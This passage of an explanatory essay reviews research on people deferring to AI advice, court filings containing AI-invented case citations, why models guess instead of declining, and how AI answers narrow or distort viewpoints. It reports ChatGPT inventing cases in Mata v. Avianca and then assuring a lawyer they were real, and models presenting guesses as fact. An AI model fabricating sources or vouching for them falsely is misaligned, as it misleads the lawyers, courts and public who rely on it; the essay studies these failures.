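The setting may also have encouraged deference, because participants can reasonably assume that an assistant provided by the researcher is there to help. They had little money at stake, since Marcoccia and colleagues paid a basic fee of 30 pence and a wrong answer cost at most ten cents. Small payments already changed what people did, so larger stakes might change it more. Experiments with soldiers and doctors partly address the problem of low stakes, because these participants have professional reasons to care about being right.

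### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

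Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 9.0 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

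They also report that about 45 per cent of responses in both groups rejected correct advice, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably far too high. They seem to have included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because that would give about the number of responses they analysed. They counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, so anyone who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

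The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI may have helped. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets volunteered in return for a few course points.

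The human analyst provides a comparison that the film experiments lacked. Members of the public changed their answers after 12.1 per cent of AI recommendations and 11.1 per cent of human ones, while cadets did so after 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is little evidence here that people defer to an AI because it is an AI. Describing the adviser as extensively tested nearly doubled how often cadets switched. However, the recommendations were only brief identifications, without the fluent explanations that a chatbot gives.

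### Doctors with faulty advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half were offered the model's advice unchanged. The other half were offered advice to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice.

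*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9 per cent for doctors given unchanged AI advice and 73.3 per cent for those whose advice had errors added in three cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores there fell by about 23 points on average. The doctors' training in AI did not fully protect them from the errors. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. Part of the difference may come from losing the benefit of good advice.

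Experience seems to protect radiologists only partly against wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for very experienced radiologists.

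Showing doctors more of the AI's reasoning may not help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a model's response was biased, doctors' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates were extremely imprecise. The doctors tended to rate the biased responses less favourably, so some may have noticed a problem without knowing the right diagnosis.

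Doctors sometimes make too little use of a model's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors with access therefore missed most of the possible gain, and a general warning to distrust AI could have made this worse.

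A more specific warning may be better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher on average than the other half, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The ratings came from three other language models, which can catch an error that only ChatGPT makes. If all four models make the same mistake, the light may well be green.

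## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers can catch a chatbot's mistakes more easily than the doctors in these trials could. A legal citation names a decision and usually gives the volume and page where it begins, so anyone with a legal database can look it up in a minute or two. Lawyers are also responsible for what they file, and their opponents gain by exposing a mistake. Even so, by late November 2026 a database of court decisions about material invented by AI listed 2,334 cases.

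### Mata v. Avianca

In the first widely known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that deadline.

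The lawyers' firm's research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, so one of them, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT. He asked it to argue the point, then to supply decisions in which a court had extended the time limit because an airline was bankrupt. It produced them, with quotations. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers' filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines.

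Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, which had invented the Varghese case, whether it was real. ChatGPT said that Varghese and the other cases were real and could be found in the main legal databases. A search of one of those databases would have shown that this was false. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people with high trust in chatbots also tended to check a chatbot's answers by asking the chatbot.

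Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies. They submitted what looked like the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too, including citations to more cases that did not exist. Schwartz eventually told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could make cases up. His account fits the first claim, that people trust a system before they know how often it errs, although he had an interest in presenting the mistake as innocent.

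In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they kept defending the cases after Avianca and the court had questioned whether the cases existed.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The figure of 2,334 is from Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

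The growth is clearest in the United States. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives the number of American entries for each year up to July 2026. Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted the ones involving a lawyer in October.

| Year | All US entries | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
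| 2026 | 668 (to July) | 361 (to October) |

Most people who filed invented material were not lawyers. In October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59 per cent) concerned people representing themselves, and 587 (39 per cent) involved a lawyer. Langham's figures for 2025 and 2026 also include eight entries for judges and six for expert witnesses. Far fewer cases have been recorded in the United Kingdom, where a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

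The rise may now have stopped. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. However, many decisions enter the database late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but on 29 December 2025 Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712. More than 200 of the older decisions must therefore have entered the database after that date, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. The fall from the first quarter to the second is least affected by this delay, and it is only 6 per cent.

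Courts have punished some lawyers severely. In June 2026, a US appeals court fined lawyers in Lnu v. Blanche $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct the filing. In Ontario, a lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

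### Why models invent citations

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining alone leads to false statements, even if every document is accurate. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

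Suppose a program has to sort a pile of statements. Half are true statements from the documents, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

*h* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*w* − *δ*

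Here *h* is the share of the model's statements that are false, *m* is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, *v* is the number of valid statements, and *w* is the number of plausible falsehoods. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions.

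If a person never appears in the documents, a model has no basis for preferring any of the 365 dates as that person's birthday, so it cannot tell right dates from wrong ones and misclassifies half of them. Doubling that error rate gives 1, and *v*/*w* is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the formula implies that almost every such birthday the model writes will be false. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, which lets them sort correct spellings from incorrect ones well.

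Most kinds of fact fall between these extremes, because the documents contain only some of them. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher sees 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times.

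A legal citation has a standard format, which appears so often in legal documents that a model can reproduce it almost perfectly. But no pattern connects an obscure case to its volume and page number, and few documents may mention that case. So the model can produce a citation that looks right but doesn't lead to a real case. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT for cases supporting a particular argument, and it needed to be able to reply that it knew of none.

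Companies train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident. A guess is worth 0.6 points on average, while declining to answer is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess is worth

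0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so the model does better by declining. The table shows the average score for a guess at other levels of confidence and other penalties.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 90% |

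Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. They do not think that adding a few tests for hallucination would help much, since companies would still compete on the others. They propose penalizing wrong answers in the main tests and stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can decline to answer when a mistake would be harmful and guess when it wouldn't. Legal research would need a high penalty, because an invented case harms a lawyer far more than being told that the search found nothing.

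Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions that Oumi also put to Google. They first had each model answer a question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also right answers, so a company choosing models by accuracy would have had a reason to reject the method. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the same method raised every model's score, whatever the penalty.

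Without that method, however, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the scoring rule made answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence. Stating the penalty made the models decline more often, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

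### Objections and newer models

The 20 per cent rule applies to models straight after pretraining and to facts with no pattern behind them, so it shouldn't be used to predict a chatbot's error rate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked at the time, likewise explains in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

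The earlier theory behind the rule also defines a fact unusually. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the theory counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the kind of text the model trains on, whether or not the statement is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia does not contain. Kalai and colleagues' newer version can treat errors as falsehoods, but only by assuming that the training text contains none. They expect models to err more when trained on real data, which does contain falsehoods.

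The argument about scoring is easier to apply to current products, though its evidence is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't show that the tests caused it. Steyvers and colleagues suggested another possible cause, that people who rate answers during training prefer long and detailed ones, and both explanations could be true.

Search doesn't remove the problem either. It fills some gaps in a model's knowledge, but when it finds nothing, plain accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

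Newer models hallucinate less in some settings, and Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the falling number of court cases. But models released at about the same time can differ widely. The website Live in the Future gives spring 2026 results for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to get right, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5 got 57 per cent of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, so it was wrong on about 37 per cent of all questions. The hallucination rate was 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

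Companies have since released newer models, so these numbers are dated. The test also uses hard questions, and the error rate would be lower in everyday use. Still, the gap between 86 and 36 per cent suggests that how often a model presents a guess as fact depends partly on how its maker trains it, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

### Why the cases continued

American entries rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, even though Mata had become news in 2023. Many people had expected the case to serve as a warning, and Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake.

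Wider use of AI could explain much of this rise even if people became more careful. If ten times as many filings used AI, and the share of them with an invented citation fell by half, the number with invented citations would still rise fivefold. Nobody knows how many filings use AI, so the database cannot show whether each one has become more or less likely to contain an invented citation.

Detection has also improved. Charlotin started his database only in 2025 and had to find the earlier cases afterwards. He now receives referrals and uses targeted searches and automated extraction. Judges and opposing lawyers also know what to look for, so they probably catch fakes they would have missed in 2023. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases then in the database as a tiny fraction of American litigation, but warns that courts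 may have missed others. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. His view is somewhat more credible because he has developed a tool for detecting fake references and would gain if people thought the problem was larger.

The best available attempt to measure how common invalid citations are in court filings is a study by Sobel, Liu and Park, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. Roughly 6 per cent were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT.

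There could still be a serious problem despite this result. If AI added one invented case to every thousand citations, the share of defective citations would rise only from 6.0 to 6.1 per cent, which would be hard to detect. Sobel, Liu and Park also stress that hallucinations are difficult to tell from human errors at this scale. But their result makes it unlikely that AI had added several percentage points to the defective share by 2025, unless human errors fell at the same time.

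Time pressure is one plausible reason why hundreds of lawyers filed citations that they could have looked up, since checking uses up some of the time that AI saves, but the database does not record deadlines or workloads. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiments, time limits lowered accuracy but did not reliably make people less selective about a chatbot's advice.

Lawyers may also have believed vendors' claims about these tools. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin reviewed the marketing of legal AI products and found that most of the main vendors had made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33 per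 cent of the time.

In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Most entries do not identify the tool, so the true share of cases involving specialist products may be higher or lower.

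A fairly reliable tool can also lead a careful lawyer to stop checking too soon. Suppose it invents one citation in 200, and each filing has 20 citations. A lawyer who checks every citation in the first five filings has a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If the lawyer then stops checking, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the next 20 filings will contain an invented citation.

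Punishment may be too uncertain to counteract this. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. In Langham's figures, the share of all American entries with a monetary sanction fell from 19 per cent in 2025 to 9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, although she describes a crackdown. Some recent cases may still lead to fines, and the entries include people without lawyers. Even so, a lawyer who skips the checks has a small, unknown chance of being caught and, if caught, a good chance of paying nothing.

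General training does not reliably prevent these errors either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware case in which the defendants complained in January 2026 that their opponents' brief contained made-up quotations and legal principles. The next day, a lawyer for the plaintiffs admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and had given training to over 200 staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay $2,500, but the court did not sanction the firm.

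The cases in that brief were real, so a program that checked only whether each citation existed would have found no errors. Sobel, Liu and Park distinguish citations to authorities that don't exist from citations that misdescribe real ones. Software can catch much of the first kind by searching a database, but someone has to read the decision to catch the second. If better tools mainly remove fake case names, the number of known incidents could fall without an equal fall in false statements about the law.

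These cases strongly support the claim that people follow wrong answers they could have caught, at least for lawyers with access to a database. They do not show how common this is, because the count omits lawyers who checked a citation, found it false and deleted it.

### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, an English force, made a similar mistake in a report that supported banning fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The report cited an earlier match that never took place, and the error was traced in January 2026 to Microsoft Copilot.

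An officer could have checked a fixture list faster than a lawyer can check a case. But in court, the opposing side receives the filing and has a reason to look for mistakes, while the supporters had no comparable chance to test the police report before the ban took effect. The invented match was one of several flaws in the report, so it may not have changed the decision.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, stepped down after a "damning" report into the force's handling of the match (Wood, 2026, *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*). In August 2026, the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for 'gross misconduct'* (2026) reports that the investigation will cover the invented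 match and other flaws in the report that included it.

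## Which views appear in AI answers

An AI answer can mislead by citing an invented court case, which anyone can discover by looking it up. It can also mislead by leaving things out, even when every sentence in it is true. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a "consensus illusion", in which an answer gives only one perspective on a disputed question and so suggests that everyone agrees.

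"Crowding out dissent" can mean three things. AI answers may contain fewer distinct claims than people would find elsewhere. They may include minority views but give them little weight. Or people may stop encountering those who hold minority views, even if the answers describe those views fairly. For example, a summary of the debate over fluoride in tap water could mention every position but give opponents only half a sentence. Someone who read a fairer summary might still never see anything an opponent wrote. There is good evidence on the number of distinct claims, some on the weight given to minority views, and very little on contact with the people who hold them.

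### Counting distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the epistemic diversity of 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave every model 200 prompts written by people, such as "write me an essay about", for each of 155 topics. The topics included general subjects such as nuclear weapons, as well as historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Each model answered once from memory and once with passages retrieved from the web, which gave 1.7 million responses.

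Another language model then split the responses into 70 million claims. A program grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" would count as another, because it adds the month.

The last step was to calculate a diversity score for each model and topic, using a formula that ecologists apply to species:

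*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of claims that belong to group *i*. If a model makes four claims equally often, the score is 4. If one of the four makes up 70 per cent of its claims and the others 10 per cent each, the score is about 2.6. A claim that a model almost never makes therefore adds little to the score.

Wright and colleagues cut down their samples until each covered about the same estimated share of the claims a model would make on the topic. Comparing equal numbers of claims would have favored repetitive models, which soon run out of new claims, over varied models, which keep producing them. The researchers also applied the method to up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. These pages covered a smaller share of the claims available on the web, so the score for search is probably too low.

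Every model scored lower on diversity than web search. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the web pages averaged 3,110, about 19 per cent higher. But newer models scored higher than older ones in three of the four model families, all but Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains. This counts against the idea that AI answers are steadily narrowing, though it doesn't rule out a later decline if models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote.

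Retrieval also raised the average score, from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues think may be because large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. The score also counts false claims as well as true ones, so smaller models may score higher because they make more mistakes. Some of the variety in small models, and some of the variety on the web, may consist of false claims.

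The benefit of retrieval was larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and it tended to be larger where the search results were more varied. The researchers searched from the United States, which may have put other countries at a disadvantage. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English article significantly more for five of eight countries, and the local one significantly more for none. Some difference is unsurprising because the prompts were in English, but an English speaker who asks about another country's history will tend to get the version already written in English.

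The comparison favours search less than it seems to, because forty results fill about four pages and almost nobody goes past the first. But nobody reads 200 chatbot answers either. The study compares what many people could see collectively, and one person asking one question will see little of the variety in either source.

Most of the claims are also small facts rather than opinions. A model could score well by listing many dates and names related to the Berlin Wall without mentioning any disagreement among historians. A low score is a reason to suspect that minority views are missing, but it can't show which ones.

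### When several answers are valid

Leaving out alternatives does no harm if there is only one right answer. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, therefore measured diversity only among valid answers. Some questions have several valid answers because they are vague, such as which continent is "the most diverse". Others are precise but allow many good answers, such as a request to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 such proofs, but when the researchers asked leading models for one ten times, every proof was Euclid's.

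Models asked to write about a famous physicist most often chose Einstein, and named only about 6 per cent of the physicists on Wikipedia's list. Across the professions tested, all the models combined named between 2 and 24 per cent of the people on the corresponding lists.

These figures are less worrying than they seem. Most people asked for a famous physicist would also say Einstein, and Euclid's proof is a good choice for a student who wants just one. A narrow default matters more when millions of people consult the same few models, because the same examples then get nearly all the attention.

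Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar also tested whether models would give the missing answers when asked for them. Ten ordinary requests produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Every model gave more when asked for several people at once, or for someone else in a follow-up. So a user who wants alternatives can often get them by asking, although someone who doesn't know they exist has less reason to ask. But when the researchers kept requesting new names, 71 per cent of those from Qwen 2.5, an older model, were invalid.

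### Which views get less weight

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) comes closer to measuring dissent than a study of which physicists chatbots leave out, because it looks at proposals for dealing with climate change. The researchers compared eight families of open models before and after post-training, the stage in which companies teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Each model answered 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising solution, 50 times each. The researchers then sorted the key terms in the answers into 48 topics.

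Post-training made some topics much more common, especially renewable energy. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for smaller models without this training. If renewable energy appeared in 20 per cent of the smaller models' answers, for example, odds 45 times as high would bring it to about 92 per cent. The paper misstates this difference in odds as the topic appearing 45 times as often.

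Alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy became less common. Budget versions of leading commercial models, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, mentioned nuclear energy much more often but mentioned alternative economic systems even less often. A view that is rare in one generation of models may therefore become more common in the next.

The same thing happened with questions about poverty and homelessness. Post-training promoted worker retraining and universal basic income, and suppressed pension reform and changes to the rules for landlords. Universal basic income is not a conventional policy, so post-training doesn't simply favour policies that most governments already have.

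Part of this narrowing comes from how the questions were worded. At least some called for a single sentence about the best solution, which leaves little room for others. A longer answer might well include the missing proposals. The baseline is also what the models wrote before post-training, not expert opinion, so the comparison doesn't show that the suppressed topics deserved more space. Peter and colleagues accept that post-training should remove some content, such as toxic material, and that this leaves open who decides which views are valuable.

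*Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026), an essay by two legal scholars, argues more broadly that models absorb minority ways of thinking from the internet but treat the majority's as the default. Abiri and Towfigh think this happens mainly because of the training data, and that later adjustments change what a model says but not what it has learned. If so, minority views remain in the model but rarely appear in its answers. Peter and colleagues' results fit that description, but they also suggest that post-training causes some of the narrowing. That is more hopeful, since a company can change post-training more easily than it can change the internet.

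Contact with dissenters is harder to measure. Abiri and Towfigh quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2007 that democracy needs "unanticipated, unchosen exposures" to different topics and ideas. A list of links can provide such exposures, because a person looking for a bus timetable may see a campaign against the bus lane. AI Overviews make these encounters rarer by reducing clicks on those links, but Agarwal and Sen did not record in their experiment whether the lost visits were to pages with unusual opinions. Many would have been to ordinary shops and reference sites.

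### One-sided summaries and attitudes

Showing opposing views on the same page may not be enough to offset a one-sided AI summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 experiment in which 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o had written the summaries from the 12 results, so they added no new information.

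Participants then rated the subject on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Those who saw a summary of benefits were 0.38 points more favourable on average than those who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects were small, about a quarter of the usual spread in people's opinions. The average participant who saw a summary of benefits was more favourable than roughly 60 per cent of those who saw none. The effects appeared even though the summary was short, the opposing results were on the same page, and people who saw a summary spent no longer reading than those who didn't.

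Participants also reported what they intended to do and whether they supported restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. Summaries of harms shifted both by about a third of a point. Summaries of benefits had smaller effects that could be due to chance, but the difference in effect between the two kinds of summary could also be due to chance.

Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A summary of harms moved attitudes by about a quarter of a point more at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the extra effect was smaller and could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or support for restrictions. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject. People who trusted AI more in general were also easier to persuade on several measures, but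 participants gave these ratings after seeing the page, which may have affected them.

The summaries were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment can't show how far real AI Overviews move opinion. It also had no summary by a named person for comparison, and a one-sided paragraph from a newspaper might have worked just as well. Participants couldn't open the results, and the researchers measured their opinions only once, straight afterwards. The experiment does show that leaving out half of the evidence, which for raw milk included the warnings, can change minds even when the missing half appears further down the page.

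### Foreign propaganda and conspiracy theories

Many minority views are false, and a system that repeated them all would be worse, though this section has so far treated the loss of a minority view as harmful. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

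In July, an NPR test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story in about three-quarters of their answers, and all six corrected the one about the monastery. Abu-Fadel (2026) gives the number of failures in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

| Source | Answers or pages | Failed to challenge the story | Share |
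|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 | 7% |
| First page of search links | 120 | 18 | 15% |

The comparison depends on what counts as a failure. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the false story, so one accurate link among ten was enough to pass. The count of 12 chatbot failures likewise excludes roughly 30 muddled answers, which were partly right and partly wrong. In one, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph. If muddled answers counted as failures, the chatbots would have failed about a quarter of the time. Counting them would be harsh, since readers of a search page also have to pick the accurate link out of the false ones.

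The search engines also included Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse than it is for most Americans. The test used only 15 stories, so a different selection could change the gap a good deal. Still, the result is evidence against the view that a list of links is always the safer place to start.

The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links.

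NPR asked its questions in English, but it cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese, apparently because state control of the media had affected their training text. The pattern also held for other countries with little press freedom. In those countries' languages, models seem to give less weight to the dissenting view, which may be the accurate one.

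An Australian audit found similar differences between old and new falsehoods. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) spent a week in January 2026 collecting AI Overviews about "chemtrails" and 15-minute cities. Believers in chemtrails think aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to modify the weather. The 15-minute city is a planning idea that puts shops and services within a short walk or ride, but some people believe it is a plot to confine residents. The researchers used both neutral searches and ones that hinted at belief in the theory, such as "15 minute city segregation".

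AI overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrail theory. For both chemtrails and 15-minute cities, they generally rejected the conspiracy theory when the search suggested it, but often briefly and without explaining why it was wrong. On 15-minute cities, 12.5 per cent of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

The example from Kasianenko and colleagues is less clear-cut. The overview said that critics focus on "the control aspect", which blurs the line between convenience and surveillance. There is no plot to lock people into their districts, but people can reasonably object to cameras and sensors in their streets. An overview that removed every mention of control would omit this legitimate objection along with the false claim.

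The ordinary results had problems too, including links to videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. The published account has no figure for how often this happened, so readers can't tell from it whether the overviews were better or worse than the links.

### True and false dissent

People probably contributed to Google's success with chemtrails. In 2015, researchers complained that pages promoting the theory ranked too high in its search results, and Google moved them down. Ideas about 15-minute cities are newer, and fewer people have had time to refute them.

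Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had already addressed, compared with 76 per cent of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which also get more news coverage, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods 20 per cent of the time, while a model using two of NewsGuard's own data filters never did. But one of the filters matches a question or answer against a list of claims that NewsGuard has already debunked, so it can't help with a claim that nobody has checked.

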